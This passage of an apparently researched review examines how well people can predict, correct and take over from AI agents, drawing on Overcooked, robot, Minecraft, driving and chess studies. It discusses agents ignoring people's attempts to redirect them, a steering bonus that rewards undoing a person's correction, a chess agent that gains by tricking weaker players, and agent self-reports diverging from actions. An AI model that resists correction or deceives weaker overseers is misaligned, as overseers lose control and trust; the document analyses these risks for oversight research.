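After each round, people rated how well the agent coordinated and whether it adapted to them, acted like a human or frustrated them. The questions did not cover whether they understood the agent or could predict it, but consistency and predictability came up often in their written comments. They called one GAMMA agent's actions "logical" and described the ordinary Fictitious Co-Play agent as inconsistent. Liang and colleagues suspect that the ordinary agent became erratic when people did things it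 had not encountered in training. If so, training with varied partners could make an agent more predictable by leaving fewer situations unfamiliar to it. That seems plausible, but a person can find an action logical after seeing it without having expected it.

### Training in more kitchens instead

Carroll and colleagues had also suggested in 2019 that self-play agents might fail with people because people lead them into unfamiliar situations, and that practising in many different kitchens might help even without new partners. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested this. Their agent trained only with itself, in kitchens randomly generated from about 10¹⁷ possible layouts. The researchers excluded the five standard layouts from training so that both the kitchen and the partner would be new to the agent in testing.

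Eighty people, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring, played short rounds with different agents in random order. The agent trained across kitchens outscored Fictitious Co-Play, although Fictitious Co-Play had trained in the test kitchen. However, the cross-kitchen agent scored lower than E3T, a method that trains an agent in one kitchen with a partner that sometimes acts at random.

Rankings from tests between programs did not fully carry over to tests with people. Agents trained across kitchens had scored higher than E3T agents with partners from other seeds, averaged over the five standard kitchens, but E3T agents scored higher with people. The comparison isn't exact, because people played in only two of the five kitchens.

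People's opinions also differed from the scores. They rated the agents trained across kitchens above E3T, and described them as the most adaptive, the most consistent and the least frustrating. These agents also collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that the agents may have lost points by giving way and by adapting to people who were playing badly. If so, they lost points for behaviour that a supervisor would want, such as following a person's slower plan even though ignoring it would deliver more soup.

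The consistency rating comes closest to measuring predictability. Encouragingly, people also rated the agents they found most adaptive as consistent, which suggests that an agent doesn't have to be rigid to seem steady. But people may have called an agent consistent only because it kept working and didn't wander about.

### Passing an onion across the counter

In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) examined what happened within the rounds to learn whether agents that score well with people cooperate with them or merely work in the same kitchen.

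Their measure assigns each action conditions that must hold before it and effects that hold afterwards. Suppose a person puts an onion on the central counter and the agent picks it up. The onion being on the counter is an effect of the first action and a condition of the second. In symbols, add(*a*) ⊆ pre(*b*), where add(*a*) is the set of facts that one player's action *a* makes true, and pre(*b*) is the set of facts that the other player's later action *b* requires. Biswas and colleagues call such a pair an interdependence.

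An interdependence is constructive if it meets two further conditions. The object must contribute to the goal, so the onion has to end up in a soup that the team delivers. The object also can't return to a player who has already held it. Otherwise, two players could raise their total by passing the same onion back and forth.

The measure also shows who tried to cooperate. Putting an onion on the counter counts as an offer because the other player could pick it up, even if they never do.

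Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students, five for a pilot and 31 for the main study. About two thirds of them had never played Overcooked. The students played with four kinds of agent, all trained with varied pools of partners: Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, COLE and HSP. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* introduced HSP specifically for people whose preferences differ from the game's score. The table compares Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional, with Forced Coordination, where it is required.

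| Agent | Score, optional | Score, required | Constructive exchanges, optional | Constructive exchanges, required | Human offers unanswered, optional | Human offers unanswered, required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 57 | 1.9 | 11.4 | 70% | 38% |
| MEP | 50 | 44 | 0.9 | 8.7 | 82% | 40% |
| HSP | 41 | 61 | 1.4 | 12.1 | 81% | 41% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 23 | 35 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 98% | 37% |

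Teams cooperated very little when cooperation was optional. Teams with COLE delivered nearly four soups per round but made fewer than two constructive exchanges, compared with the roughly eleven they would have made by passing every onion across the counter. The best team with MEP scored 80 points with an average of 1.3 exchanges. Across all the rounds in this kitchen, the correlation between score and constructive exchanges was 0.19, so the score was almost useless for judging whether the two players had worked together.

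The agents also ignored most human offers. Fictitious Co-Play ignored 98% of them, so in the few exchanges its teams made, the person probably adapted to the agent by picking up something it had put down.

The claim that agents score well while working alone fits COLE and the best teams with MEP and HSP. But teams with Fictitious Co-Play averaged only about one soup per round, so they did badly at both the task and the teamwork.

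Biswas and colleagues also paired the agents with a program that always placed onions on the counter. COLE left 89% of these offers unanswered and MEP 76%. HSP and Fictitious Co-Play left all of them unanswered and scored zero, which is odd because either agent could have cooked by itself. The counter full of onions may have disrupted them, much as the OvercookedV2 researchers found that older agents stalled when someone left plates in unusual places. An agent may therefore leave an offer unanswered because it is following its own plan or because the situation has stopped it from working. Someone trying to redirect the agent gets the same result either way, but the two problems need different remedies.

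In the optional kitchen, scores with the human proxy were again a poor predictor of results with people. HSP scored highest with the proxy at 160, followed by MEP at 140 and COLE and Fictitious Co-Play at 100 each. With people, COLE came first and HSP third. The proxy and human rounds may have differed in length, so only the rankings can be compared.

### Why agents learn to work alone

Biswas and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the way agents learn. Passing onions across the counter is faster than carrying them round, but only if the partner picks them up. Early in training, partners usually don't, so an agent that tries it wastes time and scores less. An agent that does everything itself scores reliably with any partner. Agents therefore learn to work alone, even though both players could do better by cooperating.

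Training with unfamiliar partners may strengthen this tendency. The more varied and unreliable the partners are, the safer it is for an agent not to depend on them, so learning to succeed beside an untrained partner is partly learning to succeed alone. Training that makes an agent robust to a slow or confused person could therefore also make it less responsive to someone with a better plan. None of these experiments separated the two effects, and it seems worth doing so before anyone uses such training for oversight.

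Changing the reward helped in a preliminary test. Biswas and colleagues retrained three of the methods on the reward

*r* = *r*_task + 0.3 × *r*_teaming

where *r*_task is the usual score and *r*_teaming counts constructive exchanges. The agents made steadily more exchanges during training, and their task scores stayed about the same. Working alone was therefore not the price of a good score. But no people played with the retrained agents, and an agent can learn that picking up onions earns a bonus without learning why a person put them there.

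### Kitchens that force cooperation

In Forced Coordination, score and constructive exchanges had a correlation of 0.81. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score is a reasonable stand-in for cooperation when the task requires it.

That is true mostly because every soup requires the same number of exchanges. The ingredients and dishes are on one side of the counter and the pots are on the other, so the agents can't deliver anything without their partners. Each soup takes four exchanges, three for onions and one for a dish. At 20 points per soup, COLE's average of 57 points is 2.85 soups, which need 11.4 exchanges, the same as the measured average. The same calculation comes within 2% of the measured figure for the other three agents. The number of exchanges therefore adds little to what the score already shows, and it isn't evidence that the agents understood their partners better in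 this kitchen.

The share of unanswered offers is more informative, because the layout doesn't determine it. It fell to about 40% for all four agents, including the one that had ignored nearly every offer in Counter Circuit. So agents trained with the same methods can use what a person hands them when they have no alternative. Some offers will always go unanswered in a short round because, for instance, the pots are full or time runs out.

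### Redirecting an agent that can do without you

Players in these experiments could not talk, so the main way to propose a different plan was to start carrying it out. Suppose a spill makes one side of Counter Circuit unsafe, and the person wants the agent to stay by the pots, so they put onions on the counter within its reach. The agents in this study would mostly have left those onions there and walked through the spill to fetch their own. The team would still have delivered soup, and the score would not have shown that the person had tried and failed to change the plan.

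The person might not have noticed the unanswered offers either. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025), an extended version of the paper, reports people's ratings after each round. In Counter Circuit, they gave an average of 3.33 out of 5 to the statement that their partner had responded to their attempts to work with it, and 3.31 to the statement that it had tried to work with them. Both averages are slightly but significantly above the neutral 3, although agents left 70% to 98% of offers unanswered in these same rounds. People rated responsiveness higher in Forced Coordination, so their ratings had some basis, but they were too generous to show how rarely the agents took up an offer.

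There are two reasons to interpret the unanswered offers cautiously. First, the measure counts an onion left on a counter as an offer, even if a beginner put it down only to free their hands or to collect it later. Second, the measure covers only objects that pass between players, so it misses other responses, such as stepping aside or taking the far pot because the person is using the near one. People may have had such behaviour in mind when they gave their ratings. Biswas and colleagues say they would like to extend the measure to other forms of cooperation.

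In Forced Coordination, a person can halt production by withholding the next onion or dish, or by refusing to cook what the agent passes them. This works on any agent, even if neither understands the other, because the control comes from the kitchen's layout rather than the agent's training. A designer who wants people to be able to redirect a system could likewise make some steps impossible without human input, such as a payment that needs a signature, though a slow person would then slow everything down. Training with strangers was supposed to improve on this by producing agents that respond to people even when they don't have to, but in Counter Circuit these agents mostly didn't respond this way.

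### What a one-minute game can show

Overcooked makes it easier for a person to follow what an agent is doing. The person knows the agent is trying to deliver soup and can see every object it touches, so they are unsure only about its next step, such as which pot it will use or which way it will turn. The experiments with people described here all used the fully visible game, not OvercookedV2. A person supervising a real system may not know the system's goal and often sees only part of what it does.

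Rounds are also too short for some of the problems that matter most in oversight. People don't get bored and stop watching within a minute. Errors are frequent and have minor consequences, so people get constant practice at spotting them, whereas a supervisor may wait months for a serious one. The experiments also included no agent with a goal that the person needed to block.

People also learn quickly, which makes the scores hard to interpret. About half of the participants in Liang and colleagues' experiment described themselves as new to Overcooked, and scores rose over successive rounds. Randomising the order of the agents keeps this learning from favouring any one of them, but each team's score still depends on both what the agent did and what the person had learned by then. An agent could also raise its score by steering people into habits that suit it.

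In Carroll and colleagues' 2019 study, each person stayed with one type of agent through all five kitchens and had time to learn its habits. Most later studies changed the agent every round, so they tested how well people coordinate with an agent they have just met. An overseer's position is closer to that of the people in the 2019 study.

The game is better at exposing failures than at proving success. If an agent ignores a person's plan when both can see everything and the task has only a few steps, there is little reason to expect it to do better in a more complicated job. A high score is much weaker evidence of coordination, because an agent can earn one by working alone while the person keeps out of its way. Researchers could fill this gap with a test that would be easy to run, in which they pause a round, ask the person what the agent will do next, and compare the answer with what it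 does.

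## Experiments on predicting, correcting and taking over from an AI partner

Researchers have run tests of this kind, but mostly with robots and hand-written programs rather than agents trained to cooperate with strangers. A few have also let people change how an agent behaves. These experiments are small, but they are a more direct measure of what an overseer needs than scores are.

### Naming a robot's goal before it gets there

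In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people prepare tea orders with a two-armed robot. For each order, the robot reached for a coloured cup, and the person had to work out which one and fetch ingredients of the same colour. The main test was the third order, when two cups stood close together and the person didn't know which one the robot would take.

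Each person worked with three versions of the robot. The "functional" version reached the cup without hitting anything but could wander on the way. The "predictable" version took an efficient path, and the "legible" version exaggerated its movement to one side to show its goal sooner. All the movements took the same amount of time. The researchers measured how long people took to name the right cup or start reaching for its ingredients.

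People recognised the goal a third sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with legible motion. They were by far the slowest with functional motion, but the researchers had deliberately chosen the least legible path from a small set. When the cups were far apart, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion.

Despite the time saved, the whole task was not significantly faster with legible motion than with predictable motion. In video recordings, some people identified the cup early but then hesitated and looked back at the robot to make sure. A supervisor would probably do the same, so an early clue to an agent's goal may give less extra time to act than it seems to.

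The same experiment gives reason to be cautious about questionnaires. People's ratings of how predictable the robot was and how clear its intentions were had a correlation of 0.91, although the two kinds of motion were designed to differ. Some people called the efficient path "inefficient". The researchers then asked 16 other people, who had no task to do, to imagine how the robot would move and pick the video that matched. This group chose the efficient path about 70% of the time. People who find a robot easy to work with seem to come to believe they had expected its movements. The favourable ratings of consistency and predictability in Hanabi and Overcooked could have the same cause.

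Exaggerating a robot's movements too much can also confuse people. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, limited how far the robot could depart from what an observer would expect. Within that limit, people read its intent better, but beyond it they became confused and less confident. Kebüde, Eteke and Sezgin asked 30 people to guess which object a simulated robot was reaching for. Several combinations of movement cues made their guesses faster and more accurate, but exaggeration had a negative effect.

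These results show that legible behaviour helps people, but they do not establish that partner training produces it, because that training does not directly reward an agent for revealing its goal.

### Predicting a helper's next action

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) came closest to the test of pausing a game and asking what happens next. In Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things, a human player built a house while a computer-controlled helper collected wood and stone and made tools.

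In the first of two studies, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play under each of three conditions. Every two minutes, the researchers interrupted to ask them multiple-choice questions, including what the helper would do next and what it would do if the situation were different. In one condition, people saw only the two players' views of the game. In another, they also saw a short status message, such as "Chop Birch Wood". In the third, they saw the helper's decision tree, a chart of the rules it used to choose its actions, with the active branch highlighted.

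The status message and the decision tree both helped people understand how the helper made decisions, but only the tree significantly improved their predictions compared with no explanation. This is probably because the message describes only what the helper is doing now, while the tree also shows what it will do when something changes. The improvement was modest. Judging by the published test statistics, the type of explanation accounted for about 8% of the variation in prediction scores, after excluding differences between people. The helper was also about as simple as such a program can be, since each of its trees had only four possible outcomes.

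These people only watched, but in the second study, 30 people built the house themselves. The researchers divided them into 13 novices and 17 experts by how fast they had built the house alone. Novices finished sooner with status messages than with no explanation, but they did not finish sooner with the decision tree. Experts took longer with explanations than without them. They were also slower when the display included the helper's guesses about what they were doing than when it showed only the helper's rules for choosing actions.

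The explanation that best helped observers predict the helper did not make either group of players faster. People still rated the helper with the decision tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one with no explanation. Overseers who only watch have more attention to spare than players, so they might get more from the tree, but they would lose that advantage when they took over the work.

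### Showing people the agent's next moves

Most learned agents are neural networks and have no readable rules to display. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead trained a second program on recordings of an agent's games to predict what the agent would do. The program showed its predictions of the agent's next three actions on the screen as arrows and icons.

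In an Overcooked experiment, 87 people each played with one self-play agent and one Fictitious Co-Play agent in five kitchens. One group saw forecasts of their AI partner's behavior, another saw random forecasts, and a third saw none. Real forecasts raised team scores in four of the five kitchens, while random ones didn't help. In the fifth kitchen, the two cooks' routes hardly crossed, so there was little for the forecasts to improve.

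People who saw the real forecasts also rated themselves better at predicting the agent's intentions, but the experiment did not test whether they were. They may have been reading the arrows rather than learning how the agent behaved. The forecasts covered only three actions, which lasted 0.6 seconds at the game's speed of five moves per second. That may be long enough to step out of the way, but it gives a supervisor almost no time to stop a bad decision.

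The forecasting program's accuracy also allows a direct comparison of how predictable the two kinds of agent were when they played with people.

| Kitchen | Actions forecast correctly, self-play agent | Actions forecast correctly, Fictitious Co-Play agent |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 82% | 87% |
| Double Rings | 62% | 78% |
| Double Counters | 66% | 77% |
| Matrix | 60% | 77% |
| Clear Division | 78% | 83% |

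The agent trained with varied partners was easier to forecast in every kitchen. This is some of the best evidence that such training makes agents more predictable, and it counts against the idea that an adaptable agent must be harder to anticipate than a rigid one. However, each kitchen had only one agent of each type, and an agent that often waits or repeats a move is easy to forecast whatever its training. The forecasts also came from a program that drew on nearly half a million recorded moves, far more experience than a person who has just met the agent would have.

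An overseer who relies on a display like this must also trust a second system. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate the forecasts to mislead people, which could cause serious failures.

### When an agent announces its plans

An agent could instead describe its own plans. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) used an Overcooked agent with two levels. The upper level chooses a subtask, such as fetching an onion or serving soup, and the lower level carries it out. The researchers turned the chosen subtasks into messages such as "I'm going to" followed by the subtask. Of the 38 participants, 14 read the messages, 10 heard them, and 14 received none.

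Teams without messages averaged 125 points and teams with them 114, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several people in the text group didn't notice the messages until late in the experiment. Everyone noticed the spoken messages, but they made people feel less connected to the agent. On a seven-point scale, people's ratings of connection averaged 3.2 with speech, 4.3 with text and 4.7 without messages.

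One player noticed that in the later rounds the agent kept announcing one thing and doing another. The messages were accurate when sent, because they came directly from the agent's choice of subtask. But the agent chose again ten times a second, and the messages were at least six seconds apart, so it could change its choice about 60 times before the next message. An accurate report of what an agent currently intends poorly predicts what it will do if nothing makes it stick to its choice. Training on a team score rewards sticking to a choice only if that helps the score.

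The player who noticed the mismatch began watching what the agent did instead of what it announced, as a good supervisor should. Another player complained that they couldn't tell the agent to act differently.

### Editing an agent between rounds

*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) did give people a way to change the agent. The paper begins with an example of why they might need one. A person playing Coordination Ring with an agent published by Carroll and colleagues tried to pass onions across the counter. The agent froze for about 80% of the remaining game, and the team scored nothing. When the person gave up and followed the agent's pattern, the team scored 40.

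The main experiment used agents whose behaviour was a small decision tree learned through training. Fifty people, in five groups of ten, played four rounds in each of two kitchens. Between rounds, one group could edit the tree, for example by changing what the agent did when a pot was full. A second group watched the agent retrain on their play and then saw the new tree. A third played with a fixed agent whose tree they could see, and a fourth played with the same agent without seeing its tree. The last group played with a Fictitious Co-Play agent, a neural network that nobody could view or edit.

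In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, people who could edit the tree improved over the four rounds and scored higher than those who could only look at it. Looking at the tree without being able to edit it brought no measurable benefit in either kitchen. This suggests that understanding an agent helps more when people can also change it.

Editing brought no significant improvement in the other kitchen, where the cooks depended on each other. The Fictitious Co-Play agent scored significantly higher there than every version of the tree, and in the optional kitchen its score was not significantly different from that of the version people could edit. The agent had an advantage from the start, having scored 295 in simulated games in the optional kitchen before the experiment, compared with 171 for the tree. People who already knew about decision trees improved more than others, so an editor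 like this may suit engineers better than the general public.

The study did not let people correct the agent trained with varied partners, which is the most important combination for oversight. Those who could correct an agent did so between rounds, with no time limit. They were also trying to raise the score, as the agent had been trained to do, so none of them had to stop it from doing something it would be rewarded for.

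### Agents that steer their partners

Influence can also go the other way. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, train an agent to guide its teammates towards ways of working that have scored well before. They call the method Influence-Based Team Steering, and it has three stages:

1. The designer trains five teams of agents to play in different ways. Besides the usual score, an agent earns a bonus when its action makes a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. If placing an onion on the counter raises the chance of such a follow-up within four moves from 30% to 50%, for instance, the agent's bonus is based on the 20-point increase.
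2. A neural network learns to recognise the five teams from 20 moves of play. During a new game, it estimates how closely the current play resembles each of them.
3. The final agent trains with members of these teams and earns a bonus for moving the game towards the patterns of the better ones.

For the third stage, the method gives the current play a quality score:

*Q* = sum over teams *m* of *p*(*m*) × *S*(*m*)

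where *p*(*m*) is how strongly the play resembles team *m*, and *S*(*m*) is how well that team scored, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's bonus is proportional to the rise in *Q* over the next ten moves. If *Q* falls, the bonus is zero.

Suppose there are only two teams, with scores of 1 and 0.4, and the current play resembles both equally, so *Q* is 0.7. If the agent gets its partner to play more like the better team, so that the resemblance becomes 80% to 20%, *Q* rises to 0.88 and the bonus is based on the increase of 0.18.

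Thirty people tested the method in three kitchens, ten of them alone with the agent and the other 20 in pairs with one agent. The experiment compared it with two agents trained for variety, MEP and GAMMA. In one kitchen, where onions had to pass through a longer chain of steps, people playing alone with the steering agent averaged 251 points, against 217 with MEP and 174 with GAMMA. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, pairs averaged 479 with the steering agent, against 435 with MEP and 423 with GAMMA. The other eight of the twelve comparisons showed no significant difference. The game moved on only after everyone had chosen a move, so people had more time to think than in the usual version.

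Sheng and Paleja did not test whether a person whom the agent is steering can still redirect it. The agent adjusts its actions to the pattern of play it recognises, so a person who clearly starts working in a different way might get a suitable response, provided that one of the five teams played in a similar way.

The bonus, however, rewards the agent for moving towards high-scoring play, whatever the partner wants. Suppose that in the example a person prefers the weaker team's pattern because it is safer, and shifts play until its resemblance to that pattern is 80%. *Q* falls to 0.52, but the agent loses no bonus. If the agent then brings *Q* back up to 0.88, its bonus is based on a rise of 0.36, twice as much as before. During training, an agent could therefore receive more bonus with a partner who keeps departing from the best pattern than with one who follows it, because each recovery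 brings another bonus. The bonus is small compared with the 20 points for a soup, so this may have little effect in practice. But it rewards the agent for treating a correction as a disturbance and undoing it, which an overseer would not want.

A simple, direct test would be to privately ask some players to use a slower method and count how often the team ends up using it. If the steering agent raised scores but made teams use the slower method less often, it would be harder to oversee despite being a better teammate.

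### Automated driving

Automated cars on public roads already coordinate with drivers who share their goal of avoiding a crash but have had no training with them. In an early comparison, Teoh and Kidd (2017) found that the most common collision involving Google's test cars was another driver rear-ending one. Drivers may have failed to anticipate how cautiously the cars would brake, but rear-end collisions are also common in slow city traffic, and crash records don't show what the driver behind expected. The test cars also carried people who could take control, so the record reflects their interventions as well as the cars' own driving.

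Taking over from an automated car is a separate skill from anticipating a car in the next lane. The person inside may have to notice a problem, understand the situation and act within seconds. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), five students with driving licences supervised a learned agent while a screen showed its predicted path, which is more help than most drivers would have. They were told to take over only when that path looked unsafe or illegal, or differed from what they wanted.

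This is real intervention, because people overrode the agent while it was acting and could do so before it made a mistake. But the experiment was meant to teach the agent from their corrections, not to measure how well people supervise. The students had also practised until they completed ten successful runs in a row, and they knew their job was to watch for errors. Someone who has relied on an automated car for months would find intervening much harder.

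### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have measured how well people override an agent trained for zero-shot coordination while it is working. The button in Siu and colleagues' Hanabi experiment recorded objections to an agent's moves but did not let people stop or correct the agent.

Overcooked would be a good place to start, using a kitchen with both onion and tomato soup. The experiments should test several agents per method, each from a separate training run, since most existing studies tested only one or two. Agents trained by different methods should also score about equally well with unfamiliar partners. Otherwise, people might do better with one method's agents only because those agents were more competent.

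The experiment could begin with the prediction task from *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), in which people watch three example runs by a scripted agent in a simple grid world, see the start of another run, and predict the agent's next five steps. Using this task with agents trained by different methods would show whether training with unfamiliar partners makes an agent easier for people to predict. Researchers should also compare people's accuracy with that of a simple rule, such as guessing that the agent will repeat its last move, since some agents are predictable only because they often stand still.

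People would then supervise live rounds, with one button to stop the agent and another to take over its controls. In some rounds, the researchers would tell the person, but not the agent, that a customer cannot eat onions. The agent would still earn points for onion soup, so its goal would conflict with the person's. The researchers would mainly measure how many onion soups people stopped before delivery, how quickly they acted, and how well the team did after the person took over.

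Counting needless stops would be just as important. Someone who stops the agent in every round will catch every mistake, but only by preventing it from doing any work. Suppose people catch 90% of the onion soups with both a self-play agent and a partner-trained one, but in rounds where nothing is wrong, they stop the self-play agent half the time and the partner-trained agent a tenth of the time. The partner-trained agent would then be much easier to oversee. If needless stops were equally common with both agents, partner training would have made no difference to this kind of oversight, however well the agent scored with strangers.

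Some groups should see a conflict only once in many rounds, because people watch less carefully when an agent is nearly always right.

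## Strong chess engines paired with weaker players

When a person takes over from an agent partway through a task, they have to continue from the situation it created, and a brilliant plan may be useless if they can't carry it out. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in chess in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*. They call a strong agent's move interpretable if a weaker agent can follow it up effectively. By this definition, the weaker agent doesn't need to know why the strong one chose the move.

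A chess experiment is the clearest controlled test of how well a strong agent works with a weaker partner. Two teams play each other, each with a strong senior and a weak junior. One senior is an ordinary chess engine, and the other is an agent designed to work with its junior. Because the juniors are alike, any difference in results must come from the seniors.

### Leela and Maia

The ordinary engine is Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero. It learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any person.

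The junior is Maia, a program that imitates human amateurs. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) trained Leela's type of neural network on games between people, so that it predicts the move a person would make instead of the best move. Maia has nine versions, one for each 100-point band of player ratings from 1100 to 1900. Each was trained on 12 million games from the website Lichess, where the average rating is about 1525. Maia doesn't search ahead through possible continuations, because searching made its predictions worse.

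At its best, Maia predicted about 53% of human moves, compared with 46% for Leela and 41% for Stockfish, another leading engine. Maia's accuracy is high given that chess players often have 30 or more legal moves. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports 57.1% for the latest version of Maia and 51.6% for the original on the same test.

Weakening an ordinary engine would not have produced a similar junior. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited how far ahead Stockfish could search, it lost more games, but its moves still matched those of stronger human players better than those of weaker ones.

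Hamade and colleagues used two formats. In the first, a coin flip before each move decides whether the senior or the junior makes it, much like the random handoffs that West and colleagues later used with language models. The second is hand-and-brain chess, a popular variant in which the senior (the "brain") names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the junior (the "hand") chooses a move with a piece of that type.

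### Why a worse move can be better

Suppose the senior is choosing between two moves in the coin-flip format. The first, a sharp attack, gives the team an 80% chance of winning if the next player continues it correctly and a 20% chance if not. The senior would always continue it correctly, but the junior would do so only 30% of the time. The second, a quiet move, gives a 70% chance with the right continuation and 60% with a typical mistake. The junior would find the right continuation 60% of the time.

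| Move | If the senior moves next | If the junior moves next | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp attack | 80% | 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38% | 59% |
| Quiet move | 70% | 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 60% = 66% | 68% |

An engine that calculates as if it will play every move itself would choose the attack, which leaves this team nine percentage points worse off. The quiet move is better when the junior has more than about a 26% chance of moving next.

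In hand-and-brain chess, the senior names a piece and the junior always chooses the move, so the senior has to predict that choice. Suppose the best move is a knight move worth 80%, but the junior would find it only half the time and otherwise play a knight move worth 30%. Naming the knight is then worth 55% on average. If the junior would almost certainly find a rook move worth 65%, the senior should name the rook.

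The gap between what an engine can play and what an amateur can play is probably large in real games too. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, estimates it with a simple formula. If the best move is better than the second best by Δ, a player finds it with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/Δ₀))

where Δ₀ is the smallest difference that the player can reliably notice. Barthelemy sets it at a full pawn for beginners and a tenth of a pawn for experts. When the best move is half a pawn better, a beginner finds it 62% of the time and an expert 99%. Over a line of eight such moves, counting both sides, the beginner gets everything right about 2% of the time and the expert about 95%. These are calculations from an assumed formula, not observations of people, but they show how quickly small errors make an engine's plan useless to an amateur.

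In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) found that strong engines do misjudge moves in this way. They paired Maia with a version of Leela of about the same strength and had a third program choose whenever the two picked different moves. Against a weak version of Stockfish, Maia alone scored 40% of the points and Leela alone 35%. With a strong version of Stockfish choosing, the team scored 50%, but that version would have scored 94% playing alone.

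Some of that drop was unavoidable, since the expert could choose only between the two proposed moves. But a program that tried both moves against the actual opponent before choosing brought the team to 80%, which shows that much better choices were available. Shoresh and Loewenstein think the expert chose badly because it judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. A network trained only on the team's results, which didn't see the two proposed moves, scored 54%.

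### Three ways to build a compatible partner

Hamade and colleagues tried three designs, all based on Leela:

1. The first changes the search. Leela normally explores possible continuations on the assumption that a player like itself makes every move. The new version uses Maia's predictions at the points where a junior would move.
2. The second looks only a short way ahead. It considers who might move next and what they would probably play, and picks the move with the best average result, as in the table above.
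3. The third learns by joint play. The agent plays many games in the team format with a junior, and training adjusts it to win more of them. Nobody specifies what a helpful move looks like.

All three agents did better than Leela as the senior. The best one scored 66.5% of the points against teams led by Leela, counting a draw as half a point, which is the score expected from an Elo rating advantage of about 120 points. But the same agents lost heavily to Leela in ordinary chess, where they had no junior.

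This is strong evidence that compatibility with a weaker partner is different from strength. A more capable system therefore won't necessarily be a better partner, and a developer who wants a better partner may have to give up some solo performance. How much they give up depends on how often the weaker partner takes over. An agent that hands over once in a thousand moves has little reason to play the quiet move, even if that one handover is an emergency.

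### Helping and tricking

Hamade and colleagues also examined where the extra points came from, and distinguished three mechanisms.

The first is helping, where the senior's move leads its own junior to make a smaller mistake than it would have after a move by Leela. The quiet move in the example does this.

The second is tricking, in which the senior's move leads the opposing junior into a larger mistake. Suppose a third candidate move sets a trap that gives the team a 60% chance if the opponents reply correctly and 90% if they don't. The opposing senior always sees the trap, but the opposing junior falls into it two times in three. The move is then worth 60% when the senior replies and 80% when the junior does, for an average of 70%. This is higher than the quiet move's 68%, although the trap doesn't help the senior's own junior.

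The third mechanism covers longer-term effects, which don't appear in the next junior move. For example, an agent might benefit ten moves later from steering the game towards simple positions where weak players do less damage.

The agent trained by joint play scored better than Leela as a partner, but it did not help its junior play better immediately after its moves. Its advantage must have come from tricking the other junior or from longer-term effects. Anyone who judged it by team score alone would probably have concluded that it had learned to make moves a weaker player could follow.

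Tricking is especially awkward for oversight, because a trap works only if the weaker player misreads it. Setting traps and helping both require knowing which mistakes a weaker player is likely to make, and training on the result of a contest rewards both uses of that knowledge. A supervisor has no opposing team, so a designer could avoid some of the tricking by using tasks without opponents, or by rewarding the senior only for how well its own junior continues.

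The senior can help the junior without the junior understanding its plan. If the senior leaves a position with only one legal move, any junior will follow up perfectly, including one that moves at random. The senior's play would still be interpretable by the definition that Hamade and colleagues use.

That kind of help is still valuable to someone who has to take over, but it doesn't help a supervisor decide whether to take over.

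### Juniors the agent has not met

The agents' designs used the junior's own model or many games played with it, an advantage that zero-shot coordination rules out. Hamade and colleagues therefore also tested the agents with juniors they had not been built for.

One test used models of 23 individual players as the junior partners. The median score against teams led by Leela was 53.3%, equivalent to a rating advantage of about 23 points. So some of the benefit carries over from a model of typical amateurs to models of particular people, but the typical gain is small. The median is much lower than the 66.5% score, but that score was the best of several results.

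Developers could fit an agent more closely to one person if they had a good model of that person, but until recently building one took a lot of data. *Matilda* (2026), a paper on modelling how individuals play, reports that retraining Maia on one person's games improved its predictions by 4 to 5 percentage points but required at least 5,000 games, and that with about 1,000 the ordinary Maia was often better. A newer method needs only about 20 of the person's games, but it starts from millions of games by other people, and few jobs that need oversight have records like that.

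When agents built for a junior partner at one skill level were paired with a junior at the other, they kept more of their advantage in one direction than in the other. A developer therefore can't tell from the size of a skill gap alone whether an agent will work with a new partner, and would have to test each change of partner.

The most important transfer result for oversight is that the agents failed with a junior that was as strong as the one they were built for but played in a different style. They had apparently learned to cope with a particular pattern of mistakes rather than with weak play in general.

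Comparisons by McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg suggest why. The Maia versions for the lowest and highest rating bands chose the same move in 65% of positions, a higher rate of agreement than between any version of Maia and any ordinary engine they tested. In this respect, a weak amateur is more like a good amateur than like a weak engine. If that holds in other kinds of work, a weaker AI model may be a poor substitute for a human supervisor even when the two are equally good at the task, because the senior needs to know where each of them goes wrong.

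### No people at the board

No humans played in these experiments. Maia is a better stand-in than most, but it plays the move it predicts is most likely, so it makes fewer of the odd blunders that individuals make. Random handoffs may also lead to positions that rarely arise between amateurs, for which Maia had less human play to train on.

Shoresh and Loewenstein checked this second problem by having Maia and Leela share games at random and comparing their proposed moves when these differed. Maia still favoured captures, checks and castling, as people tend to. But it proposed backward moves at least as often as Leela, although people often overlook them. So Maia seems to remain humanlike in shared games, though not in every respect.

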